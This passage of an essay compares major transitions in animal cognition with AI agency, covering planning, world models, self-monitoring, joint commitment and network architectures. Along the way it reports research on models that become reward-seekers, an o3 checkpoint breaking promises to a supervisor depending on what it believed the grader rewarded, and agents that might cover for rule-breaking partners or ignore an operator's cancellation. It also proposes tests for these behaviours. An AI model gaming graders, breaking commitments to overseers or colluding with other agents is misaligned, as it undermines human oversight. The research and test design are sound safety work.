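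The experiment closely resembles the rat experiment in one respect. No rewards followed the fine-tuning, so the models could not have learned by trial and error that the new behaviour would be rewarded. They had to combine a new belief with a goal they already had. But the experiment is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation, because the documents changed which behaviour earns the grader's approval, not what approval is worth. A strict devaluation would teach the model that scores no longer affect anything, then test whether it still pursued them. This would also bear on a question that Højmark and colleagues leave open, whether a reward-seeking model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means, for instance to avoid modification. A model that sought approval only as a means should stop seeking it once approval had no effect.

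Of the tests considered so far, this one bears most directly on dangerous agency, because it can show a system acting on a goal that its developers did not authorise and would object to. It does not measure whether the system could do serious harm. It offers some lead time, since a developer can run it on checkpoints months before release. However, it requires access to the weights, and fine-tuning 36 models per checkpoint is expensive.

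### Why varied training might produce reward-seekers

Longer training made Adams's rats less sensitive to what their actions earned, but it made o3 more sensitive to what it believed would earn a high score. The most likely reason is the variety of tasks in training. The rats did one thing in one box, where a fixed response worked well. A large reinforcement learning run contains many different tasks, and a fixed response that works on one is no use on the next.

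Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced more often. If 1,000 successful updates all come from one kind of task, a trick specific to that task and the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward could each receive 1,000 reinforcements. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific trick receives about 10, while the general strategy can still receive 1,000. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of this reasoning, in which enough task diversity lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very improbable.

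Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the amount of computing held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If this is right, developers face a trade-off, because the variety they add to training to make models more generally capable also favours reward-seeking.

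The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. In the post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to replicate the contrastive beliefs result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the o3 result may not generalize to other models. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and compare their grader gaps.

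A related framework borrows its central equation from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in how common a trait is, from one training update to the next, obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a given output shows it, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The last term is zero for any trait that we can determine from the output alone. Suppose that 10% of outputs involve guessing what the grader wants, and that an update makes those outputs 1.5 times as probable. The trait rises to 15%, and the covariance is 0.05. This can happen even if the grader didn't reward the guessing itself, as long as guessing was more common in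 outputs that scored well, which is why Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker.

They tested the equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, as it learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with someone's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions swayed the model's answers over the course of training. This supports using the equation to account for changes more than to predict them, because it is true by definition and ω is known only after the update.

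Measuring selection pressure could still give some early warning, because selection acts on a trait long before the trait is common. If one output in 1,000 shows some unwanted form of reasoning, and each update makes such outputs 10% more probable relative to the rest, the reasoning would reach half of all outputs after about 72 updates. A developer who noticed it only at 1% would have about 48 updates left, while one who measured the pressure at the start would have all 72. But real pressures don't stay constant, and a trait that never appears in the sampled outputs gives no covariance to measure.

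## Planning, self-monitoring and joint action

A rat that passes a devaluation test evaluates a single action by its expected outcome and how much the rat currently values that outcome. Planning extends this calculation to a sequence of actions, so an animal can take a first action that brings no benefit by itself but makes a later one possible. Dennett's Popperian creatures and animals on the "imagination" rung of Ginsburg and Jablonka's ladder both plan in this sense.

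### Choosing among imagined actions

A planner imagines an action, predicts where it would lead, imagines what it could do from there, and continues for some number of steps. It then compares the imagined outcomes and takes the first step of the best sequence. For two steps, the value of a first action a is

Q(a) = Σ P(s | a) × max over b of [ P(food | s, b) × V(food) ],

where the sum runs over the places s that a might lead to, and b is an action available once the animal gets there. Suppose the left tunnel leads to room 1 in 90% of cases, and the best action in room 1 finds food half the time. The right tunnel leads to room 2 in only 60% of cases, but room 2 always has food. If the food is worth 1 and the tunnels otherwise lead nowhere, going left is worth 0.45 and going right 0.6. A rat that learned about the tunnels on one day and the rooms on another could work this out without ever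 having gone from a tunnel to food.

The work of planning grows quickly with the number of steps. An animal with four possible moves at each step has 4,096 sequences of six moves to consider, and about 268 million sequences of fourteen.

Evidence that animals plan often comes from experiments with tools. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens could prepare for future tool use. The ravens had learned to drop a stone into a box to release food. With the box out of sight, the experimenters offered them a tray holding the stone and several useless objects, then brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens picked the stone in roughly four out of five trials and usually used it when the box returned. They also succeeded after a 17-hour delay.

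Johan Lind offered an associative explanation in 2018. During training, food had often followed the stone but never the other objects, so the stone could have become attractive in itself. If each rewarded use moves the stone's stored value a tenth of the way toward the value of the food, 30 uses bring it to 96% of that value, while the useless objects stay at zero. A raven would then pick the stone because it likes the stone, and use it later because seeing the box triggers the trained response. Lind simulated a learner of this kind, with no representation of the future, and its choices were much like the ravens'.

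The ravens may still have been planning, but the experiment could not separate planning from a learned preference, because the useful object was also the one that had earned them the most food. A stronger experiment would offer several tools that had earned equal amounts of food, with only one useful for the upcoming task. Language models would need a different test, because human writing contains many examples of people preparing for later needs, such as packing an umbrella, and a model could imitate these without planning.

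### Where planning pays

Because planning is demanding, we expect it to evolve only where simpler methods do badly. *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes an argument by MacIver and colleagues that the move onto land created such conditions. Even clear water blocks so much light that most of what a fish can see is already within striking distance, and fish have very fast escape reflexes suited to this. An animal can see at least a hundred times as far in air, which gives it time to plan.

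Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested part of this argument by simulation. A prey animal used either planning or habit to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. When planning, the prey imagined its own moves and the predator's, chose one move, then planned again from its new position. It could imagine up to 5,000 states, which let it look about six moves ahead when safety was at least fourteen moves away. When using habit, the prey picked from paths that had worked before, favoring the more successful ones, and followed its chosen path to the end whatever the predator did.

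They first varied how far the prey could see in an open space resembling mid-water. Seeing farther significantly benefited prey that could imagine 1,000 or 5,000 states, but not prey that could imagine only 100. Still, prey that acted from habit survived about as often as the best planner, because the successful routes were nearly all alike and mostly kept to the edges.

They then added obstacles, as on land. Planning had a clear advantage only at medium levels of clutter, where open and closed areas alternate as they do in a savanna. There the prey could hide, double back and use cover in response to what the predator had just done, and fixed paths did much worse. When clutter was light or heavy, habit again did about as well as planning.

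The comparison is somewhat biased towards planning. The planner had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, which no real animal has. The habitual prey could not abandon a path even when the predator was standing on it, whereas a real animal acting on habit can still respond to what it sees. The size of planning's advantage is therefore uncertain, though it seems plausible that planning is most useful where many different futures are possible.

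A test for planning in machines has to use tasks where fixed routines do badly. Where a routine works, an agent that plans and one that acts from habit will score the same, as the two kinds of prey did in open water. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent on varied, changeable tasks should expect more pressure toward planning than one who trains it on a few predictable tasks.

### Plans inside a network that nobody built to plan

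Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but they let it run three rounds of internal processing before each move. The network played well, and played better when it had to stand still for a few moves first, which suggested that it was using the extra time to plan.

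Bush and colleagues counted this as planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

For the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes used only the part of the network's activity that corresponded to that square, yet they did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed this information. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

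The evidence for the second condition consists mostly of examples. In one, the arrows first traced a short but impossible route for a box, then shifted to a longer one. Several routes also grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the experimenters held the player still for five moves, the arrows became steadily more accurate. This looks like a search that discards bad plans, but a network gradually correcting its predictions might produce similar arrows.

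The pain–pleasure information in Gemma largely failed to meet the third condition. To test this condition in their network, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's internal activity so that it represented squares on the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route as part of the plan. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after changes of similar strength in random directions.

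| Layer altered | Player's route: probe direction | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random directions worked much better than others, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the player's route, so those averages are an unreliable baseline. The last row for boxes gives a clearer comparison, because random changes there almost never worked. Since the network completed the level by the planted route, the arrows were a plan it acted on and not just a by-product of its next move.

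This is stronger evidence of planning than the ravens provided. The network never saw human text, so it can't have been imitating descriptions of planning. But Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which concepts the network would plan with. They guessed well for a game on an eight-by-eight grid, but nobody has an equally short list of candidate concepts for an agent that runs a company's purchasing. They also found some evidence of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they regard it as an open question whether any ordinary network can learn to plan in any environment.

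They also examined checkpoints taken every million moves over the first 50 million moves of training. The better the probes could read the plans at a checkpoint, the more extra puzzles the network solved when it had time to think. So the plans and the behaviour that depends on them emerged at about the same time. A developer reading the network's activity would have learned the content of its plans, but would have had little warning before it began to plan.

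### A marker with a proof

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that covers a whole class of agents at once. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
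- The agent sees the full state of the environment, and always does the same thing given the same history and the same goal.
- For every goal made of up to n sub-goals, including goals of the form "do this or that", the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

If all this holds and n is greater than 1, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can extract a world model with an error of at most

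|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate that comes out of the agent.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a worn-out door opens when the agent pushes it. We ask the agent to push 100 times and have the door open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The agent must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so we can estimate how often the door opens by raising the number 30 until the agent's choice flips. The agent could not choose well on so many of these goals unless its choices somehow contained the answer.

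Some values of the formula show how much the agent has to know.

| Longest goal (n) | Permitted shortfall (δ) | True probability (P) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20% | 50% | 25 points |
| 101 | 20% | 50% | 8 points |
| 1,001 | 90% | 50% | 7 points |
| 101 | 20% | 1% | 1.6 points |

An agent that performs only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on thousand-step goals must know roughly as much as a far more reliable agent with shorter goals. In the last row, the permitted error is larger than the probability, so an agent can meet the condition without knowing that a one-in-a-hundred accident can happen.

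This has the same form as the argument for a transition marker. The observable trait is success at many long goals, and the hidden capacity is a world model. The claim that the trait requires the capacity is a theorem here, whereas in the arguments for unlimited heredity and unlimited associative learning (UAL) it is a plausible conjecture about living things. The theorem holds for any training method and any internal design, so it also avoids the problem of derived versions. An agent that learned everything by imitating human text must still contain a world model if it meets the theorem's conditions.

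The theorem can also be positive-only, like UAL. An agent with excellent knowledge but poor judgement might fail the conditions, and Richens and colleagues point out that probes could then find a model that their method misses. But they also prove a limited negative result, that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action without having an extractable world model. So world models become necessary only when goals take several steps, which fits the idea of a threshold.

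Real systems will rarely satisfy the assumptions exactly. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption, but the extracted model's average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. It also shows that the agents can be less general than the original proof required.

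The theorem's assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is more problematic. Sokoban violates it, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Most of the situations that worry people about AI violate it too, since an agent can't undo leaking a document or deleting a backup. The theorem as Richens and colleagues state it doesn't cover these cases, though the Sokoban network does plan in an environment where some moves are irreversible.

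The theorem identifies information contained in the agent's choices, but it doesn't show that the agent uses its model for planning or anything else. Showing that a plan drives behaviour still requires an experiment like the one on Sokoban. The theorem also doesn't show which goals the agent will adopt, because the tester supplies the goals.

The marker's biggest drawback as a warning is that it comes too late. An agent that reliably completes long sequences of sub-goals is already highly capable, and a developer who has confirmed this has reason to be concerned even without the theorem. The extracted model could still be useful, because it would show what the agent expects to follow from its actions. For example, a developer might find out whether the agent can predict which actions lead to its being switched off.

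Richens and colleagues also suggest that their result could explain away some theories of how advanced cognition evolved, such as those that attribute it to complex social life. Their tasks are simple navigation choices for a single agent, and an animal that had to get them right the first time or die would need a world model even without social pressure. Mugan and MacIver's prey are in a similar position. But the theorem shows only that such tasks would have been enough, and it doesn't establish whether our ancestors faced them.

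### Knowing when not to answer

An agent that plans also benefits from knowing how good its information is. Researchers test animals for this kind of self-monitoring by letting them skip trials. In one early design, monkeys judged whether a box on a screen contained many dots or few, and could press a third button to skip. They skipped most often when the number was near the boundary between the two. The monkeys may have sensed their own uncertainty, or they may have learned that boxes with a middling number of dots rarely brought a reward and treated "skip" as the right answer for those boxes.

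Robert Hampton ruled out this explanation in 2001 by making the monkeys decide before the test appeared. Two rhesus monkeys each saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a guaranteed but less tasty pellet. On some trials they had to take the test, and both monkeys were less accurate on these than on the tests they chose. When Hampton showed no picture at all, they declined more often. Nothing on the screen indicated how hard the test would be, so the monkeys must have been using something internal, such as how strong the memory was. Researchers still disagree about whether responding to a weak memory amounts to knowing that one has forgotten.

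How often a monkey opts out depends on the payoffs as well as on self-knowledge. If the pellet is worth 0.6 of a peanut, it should take the test only when its chance of being right is above 60%. If the pellet is worth nothing, even a monkey with perfect knowledge of its own memory should always take the test.

Something similar exists for language models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, poses factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

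guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and declines to answer 20, its rate is 50%. The capability scores below are from the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

| Model | Capability score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
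| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

The figures for the two GPT models and the capability scores for Carbon and Opus come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rate for Opus comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the capability score for Argon comes from its announcement of the index (2026) the day before.

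Astra and Carbon are two points apart in capability, but on questions they don't answer correctly, Astra guesses more than five times as often as Carbon. Capability and guessing therefore seem only weakly linked, even though the capability index gives a 5% weight to not guessing. In Tomasello's sequence, a sense of one's own uncertainty appears with the early apes, after several other abilities. AI models with nearly the same general skill differ widely in how often they act on such a sense.

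A low guessing rate isn't enough to establish self-monitoring, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Carbon's net score on the test rules this out. The net score is roughly the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, and Carbon's is 54. Together with its guessing rate, this implies that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and didn't fully answer the rest. The same calculation for Opus, with a net score of 48, gives about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus got more questions right, but when the models gave a right or wrong answer, Carbon was right about 93% of the time and Opus about 79%.

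We would expect that pattern if Carbon can tell which answers it knows. Opus and Astra may be able to tell too, but have a lower threshold for answering, like the monkey whose pellet is worthless. If training rewards correct answers and treats a wrong answer no worse than a blank, guessing is the best policy however good a model's self-knowledge is. A tester could adapt Hampton's design by asking each question twice, once with the option to decline and once without, and comparing the forced accuracy on questions the model had declined with the accuracy on those it had chosen to answer. A large difference would indicate self-monitoring, however often the model guesses.

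Evidence of self-monitoring would still be ambiguous as a warning. A model that can detect when a task is beyond its ability can stop and request human help, which makes it safer. The same ability would help a model with an unauthorised goal to act only when it estimated a high chance of success. Self-monitoring indicates how carefully a system can pursue a goal, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on the goal.

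### From intentional agents to shared ones

Tomasello's account treats planning and self-monitoring as successive layers of control. A goal-directed agent, such as an early vertebrate, pursues a goal and notices whether it has succeeded. An intentional agent also considers possible actions before performing one and can hold back an impulse, like a squirrel that pauses on a branch before deciding whether to jump. A rational agent also supervises its own decision-making. It understands something of why things happen and can notice that it doesn't know enough to decide.

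The last step is socially normative agency, called shared agency in the earlier comparison. Two early humans hunting together formed a joint goal, took on roles and held each other to them. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, distinguishes this joint agency from collective agency, in which a whole group regulates its members. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) describe joint commitments in which "we" takes priority over "me". Children show that they recognise the norms of such a commitment by protesting when a partner abandons it. According to Tomasello, children can give reasons for their actions and hold one another responsible by the age of six or seven.

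In 2006, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello compared children aged 18 and 24 months with three young chimpanzees raised by humans. The children and chimpanzees did tasks with an adult partner. Some tasks produced a reward that neither partner could get alone, and others were just games. The chimpanzees cooperated on some reward tasks but took little interest in the games. When the adult stopped taking part at a set point, the children regularly tried to get the adult to join in again, but none of the chimpanzees ever tried to.

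Tomasello takes this as evidence that the children had a joint goal, while the chimpanzees had an individual goal that happened to require another person's help. But the comparison included only three chimpanzees, and their partner belonged to another species. How humans came to differ is also disputed. Tomasello and Ivan González-Cabrera attribute the change to a combination of foraging together and raising children together. Planer argues that their model has at least two problems, concerning the ability to think about one's own thinking and social bonds, respectively.

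### The ladder applied to artificial agents

Tomasello's 2025 advice to designers of AI models draws on a history in which a series of different control systems came first and shared agencies, coordinated through language, came last. This implies that each layer builds on the earlier ones. If that were true of AI, a system with the last layer would also have all the others.

Present agents don't fit this order. They had language from the start, and they have the lower layers to very different degrees. An agent that books a cinema ticket pursues a goal and checks the result. The agent that Arghal and colleagues studied coped with altered mazes, which looks like intentional agency, but it sometimes went out of its way for a useless key. On the rational layer, some of the models with the best general scores rarely guess, while others guess most of the time. Physical skills, which animals had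 first, are developing late in AI, though quickly. In Artificial Analysis' trial version of a robotics test, leading language models can now do most of the basic tasks.

Shared agency is the hardest layer to judge. AI agents now often work in teams, where one agent divides up a job, others do the parts, and they report to each other in ordinary language. Outwardly, these teams have the common goal, separate roles and communication of Tomasello's joint action. Early humans also needed commitments to each other, because either partner might take all the meat. Agents that are copies of one model and follow the same operator's instructions may coordinate well without such commitments, as the cells of a body do.

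The promise-breaking experiment with o3 offers some evidence about commitment. Whether the late checkpoint kept its word to a supervisor depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. This shows that a system can make promises fluently without being bound by them. A partner whose word depends this heavily on a third party's approval has not made a joint commitment in Tomasello's sense. The checkpoint had no safety training, so released models may well behave differently.

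A version of Warneken's experiment for AI teams would have one agent go silent halfway through a shared job. An agent that just finished the job alone would resemble the chimpanzees, and one that asked its partner what had happened would resemble the children. However, asking is easy to imitate because human text contains so many examples of it. A harder test would give the remaining agent an incentive to break its commitment, such as a separate task with a higher score, and record whether it leaves, stays, or asks to be released first.

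What a pass means for safety would depend on the team. It is reassuring if an agent keeps its commitments to the person it works for, but an agent that keeps its commitments to other agents might cover for a partner that had broken a rule, or continue with a joint goal after the operator had withdrawn it. A developer could test this by telling only one member of a team that the operator has cancelled the job, then recording whether that agent tells the others and whether they stop.

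## Changes in how nervous systems route information

In a nematode worm, signals travel mostly one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In a fruit fly, many also travel back, so the result of one stage of processing can change an earlier stage. Barron and colleagues think the major transitions in cognition were changes of this kind in computational architecture, not the arrival of particular abilities. Computational architecture consists of a nervous system's basic operations, representations, memory and control flow. Control flow is the route that information takes through the system, including whatever can alter that route.

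The idea is attractive for AI because someone with access to a system's design can check its architecture without relying on a test that the system could pass by mimicry.

### Five architectures

The hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a *decentralised* architecture. It has a net of nerve cells but no brain, and its sensors act on nearby muscles through local connections. Without nerves, the cells of a body have to coordinate through chemicals, which spread slowly and imprecisely, so nerve nets made larger bodies workable. Nerve nets could also divide into separate networks. The hydra has three, for narrowing its body, for contracting into a ball and for stretching in response to light. Animals with this architecture can habituate and learn simple associations, like the sea anemones that learned to expect a shock.

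The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* has a *centralised* nervous system. Two clusters of nerve cells in its head receive signals from the main sense organs and send commands down parallel cords. A hub reduces the wiring needed, since linking ten organs directly to one another takes 45 connections, while linking each to a hub takes ten. Centralisation made complex bodies with limbs possible, along with learning that combines several senses or depends on context. Barron and colleagues also cite evidence that worms can learn about a combination of stimuli as something different from its parts. If that is right, the distinction that Bronfman and colleagues drew between limited and unlimited learners is less clear.

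Insect brains have a *recurrent* architecture. Maps of the fruit fly's brain show two-way loops between regions that process sensation and regions that prepare movement. Activity can keep circulating in a loop after a stimulus has gone, which gives the animal a working memory and lets it connect events separated in time. The fly's brain can also send a copy of a motor command to its visual system to cancel the apparent motion caused by the fly's own turning.

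In vertebrates and cephalopods, several looping subsystems work on the same information in parallel and influence one another. Barron and colleagues call this a *laminated* architecture. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia select goals, and loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach them. Practice shifts some control of a movement from the cortex to the cerebellum. Because the pathways overlap in function, one can evolve a new use while the others keep the old one.

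The last type, which Barron and colleagues attribute to humans, is *reflective*. In computing, a reflective program can read and change its own code. Similarly, a person can represent how they are doing a task and change it, for example by deciding to do the hardest part first. People can use language to instruct each other to make such changes. Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection depended on language or the reverse.

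The evidence is best for recurrence, where researchers can compare wiring maps of the fly and the worm. Even there, the classification takes some judgement, since the worm also has some recurrent connections and counts as centralised only because the main flow of information is one-way. The evidence for reflection is much weaker. Barron and colleagues point to the frontal parts of the brain but name no pattern of connections by which an anatomist could recognise a reflective brain. They present the whole account as a possible history of the transitions, because brains don't fossilise. The project's funder, Templeton World Charity Foundation, likewise calls much of the project speculative in its description, *The Major Transitions in the Evolution of Cognition*.

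### Efficiency first, abilities later

A network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it is large enough. In *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, Klein (2022) argues that more complicated brains evolved because they needed fewer resources to do the same work. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses 20% of its energy. A recurrent network, which contains loops, can reuse the same cells for several steps, while a one-way network needs another layer for each step. Recurrence could therefore have spread because it did an old job with fewer resources, without adding any ability at first.

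The main difference from a ladder of abilities is that each architecture builds on earlier ones without being better than them. A centralised brain is vulnerable to a single injury, and a recurrent one needs more training before it is useful. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. Barron and colleagues therefore describe a tree, in which many branches do well without the later changes.

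Ginsburg and Jablonka propose the reverse order, in which selection favoured better learning and the nervous system changed to support it. Saberi thinks both accounts could be right, to degrees that vary between transitions, because what an animal does affects which wiring is efficient. The order matters for early warning because, if learning comes first, the new behaviour may already be present when the structure appears.

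### What a simpler machine cannot recognise

In 2024, Klein and Barron used the hierarchy of formal automata to compare architectures, according to *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, a post on computational neuroscience. An automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string of symbols and checks whether it follows a grammar, which here means any set of rules for forming strings. Each level of grammar corresponds to a class of automaton (Petersson, 2005), and the classes differ mainly in their memory.

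A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Consider the grammar whose strings consist of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, such as AABB or AAABBB, with no limit on length. No finite-state machine can recognise it, for the following reason:

1. Suppose a machine has 100 states, and we give it every run of As from length 0 to length 100.
2. There are 101 runs and only 100 states, so at least two runs, say 40 As and 73 As, leave it in the same state.
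3. From that point on, it has to treat the two runs alike.
4. If it accepts 40 As followed by 40 Bs, as it should, it also accepts 73 As followed by 40 Bs, which breaks the rule.

Adding states only postpones the failure to longer strings. A pushdown automaton solves the problem with a stack, a memory in which items are added and removed only at the top. It adds an item for each A, removes one for each B, and accepts the string if the stack empties exactly at the end. English has sentences with a similar structure, such as "The mouse the owl the boy saw caught squeaked", in which three nouns are followed by their three verbs. More powerful machines can write on a tape as long as their input, and Turing machines, at the top of the hierarchy, have a tape with no limit.

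Nerve nets and centralised brains both belong to the finite-state level on this scheme, and the later transitions allow longer and more deeply nested dependencies. In *Toward a Computational Framework for Cognitive Biology*, Fitch (2014) argues that humans, unlike most other species, tend to find tree structures in sequences, which requires something like a stack in the brain.

No brain has unlimited memory, though, so strictly speaking every brain is a finite-state machine, and people lose track of embedded clauses at about the third level. A behavioural test can't show whether a system uses a stack, because a finite-state machine with enough states can pass any test with strings of limited length. To find out, we have to look at how the system works internally.

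Plants provide another reason for caution, because they can evidently move up the lower levels of the hierarchy without nerve cells. A Venus flytrap counts touches before it closes. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* shows that modelling this behaviour takes a more powerful automaton than modelling that of the sundew or *Mimosa*, but it leaves open whether the counting is cognitive.

### Eight hundred networks learn seven grammars

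In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on 800 artificial neural networks of three main designs. The feed-forward networks took in a whole string at once and passed it through in one direction. The plain recurrent networks moved a sliding window along the string and carried an internal state from each position to the next. The gated recurrent networks did the same but also had components called gates, which control how much of the old state to keep and make training more stable.

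Networks of each design had 32 to 512 neurons and one to three hidden layers. Some were also "laminated", with their hidden layers split into two channels that joined only at the end. The recurrent networks had windows of one to twelve letters.

For each type of grammar, Voudouris and colleagues generated 500 strings that obeyed the rules and 500 that broke them, all twelve letters long and drawn from a six-letter alphabet. They trained the networks on most of the strings and tested them on the rest, where guessing would score 50%. They then used a regression to estimate each design's score with the number of neurons, layers and other variables held equal.

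| What makes a string grammatical, from simplest to most complex | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains only permitted short sequences | 96.5% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Certain short sequences also appear | 91.2% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| They appear a limited number of times | 92.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| They appear in a set order | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| A block repeats a multiple of two or three times | 86.8% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
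| The second half repeats, mirrors or pairs with the first | 92.5% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Letters match across three thirds of the string | 92.8% | 93.2% | 96.5% |

Gated networks did best on every grammar, and their lead over feed-forward networks was largest on the three most complex ones. On the last grammar, they made about half as many errors as feed-forward networks. Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward networks on five of the seven grammars, which Voudouris and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them. The researchers compare this to the barrier around an evolutionary transition, where intermediate forms do worse than the forms before and after them.

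The advantage they call qualitative is that a recurrent network can take a wider range of inputs. A feed-forward network built for twelve letters must take all twelve at once, while a recurrent network can take them all together or piece by piece. The recurrent network has no advantage when it takes them all together.

The scores show a difference of degree. Every string had twelve letters, so a finite-state machine could in principle have recognised all seven grammars, and the networks seem to have learned shortcuts of that kind. In the second-to-last grammar, the letters that had to match were six places apart, and the networks did best with a window of seven letters, just wide enough to include both. In the last grammar, they were four places apart, and the best window was five. So the experiment supports the claim that recurrence makes some patterns easier to learn with limited resources,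 but it doesn't test the boundary that the As and Bs illustrate, which would require strings longer than any in training.

An experiment with human learners also favours recurrence. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) found that both kinds of network could learn grammars in as few trials as people did, but the recurrent networks' progress from trial to trial was closer to people's.

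Lamination did not improve performance. Laminated networks scored 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on the three hardest grammars, and the drop was largest in plain recurrent networks, at 0.9 points. This is weak evidence against the fourth transition, because the subsystems of a laminated brain interact constantly and the two channels in these networks did not. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination needs further mechanisms to coordinate the channels, or harder tasks, to improve performance.

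### Is a transformer recurrent?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes once through a fixed series of layers, from first to last. The model can use stored results from earlier in the text, but each layer receives only results from the layers below it. The output of one pass can return to the first layer only as the token the model has just written.

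A transformer that answers in one token is therefore a feed-forward system, but one that writes out its reasoning first has a loop, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. This loop is recurrence by Barron and colleagues' description, but it carries very little information. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens sends at most about 17 bits back to its first layer with each token, whereas the loops in a fly's brain carry the activity of many cells at once.

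If this counts as recurrence, then every transformer that generates text has a recurrent loop, including the models of 2019, which could barely keep a story consistent. The presence of a loop therefore doesn't distinguish capable agents from harmless text generators. A more useful measure would be how much the system depends on the loop. A developer could estimate this by altering or deleting parts of the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

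A network design that returns the model's internal activity directly to the first layer, instead of turning it into a token, would be worth watching for. Researchers at Meta built an experimental model of this kind, Coconut, in 2024. The design lets more information pass from one step to the next, but it also removes text that a human could have read. A developer can see such a change in the design before training starts.

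### Memory, tools and teams

Much of what makes a model an agent is added after training, in the surrounding software. Voudouris and colleagues note that even the most powerful computational architectures are equivalent to simple recurrent systems with better memory. A model that can write notes to a file, read them back and revise them resembles a Turing machine, which is a finite-state controller with a tape. Adding the file changes the computational class of the whole system without changing the network. Similarly, a model that is bad at counting can write and run a short program that counts As and Bs perfectly.

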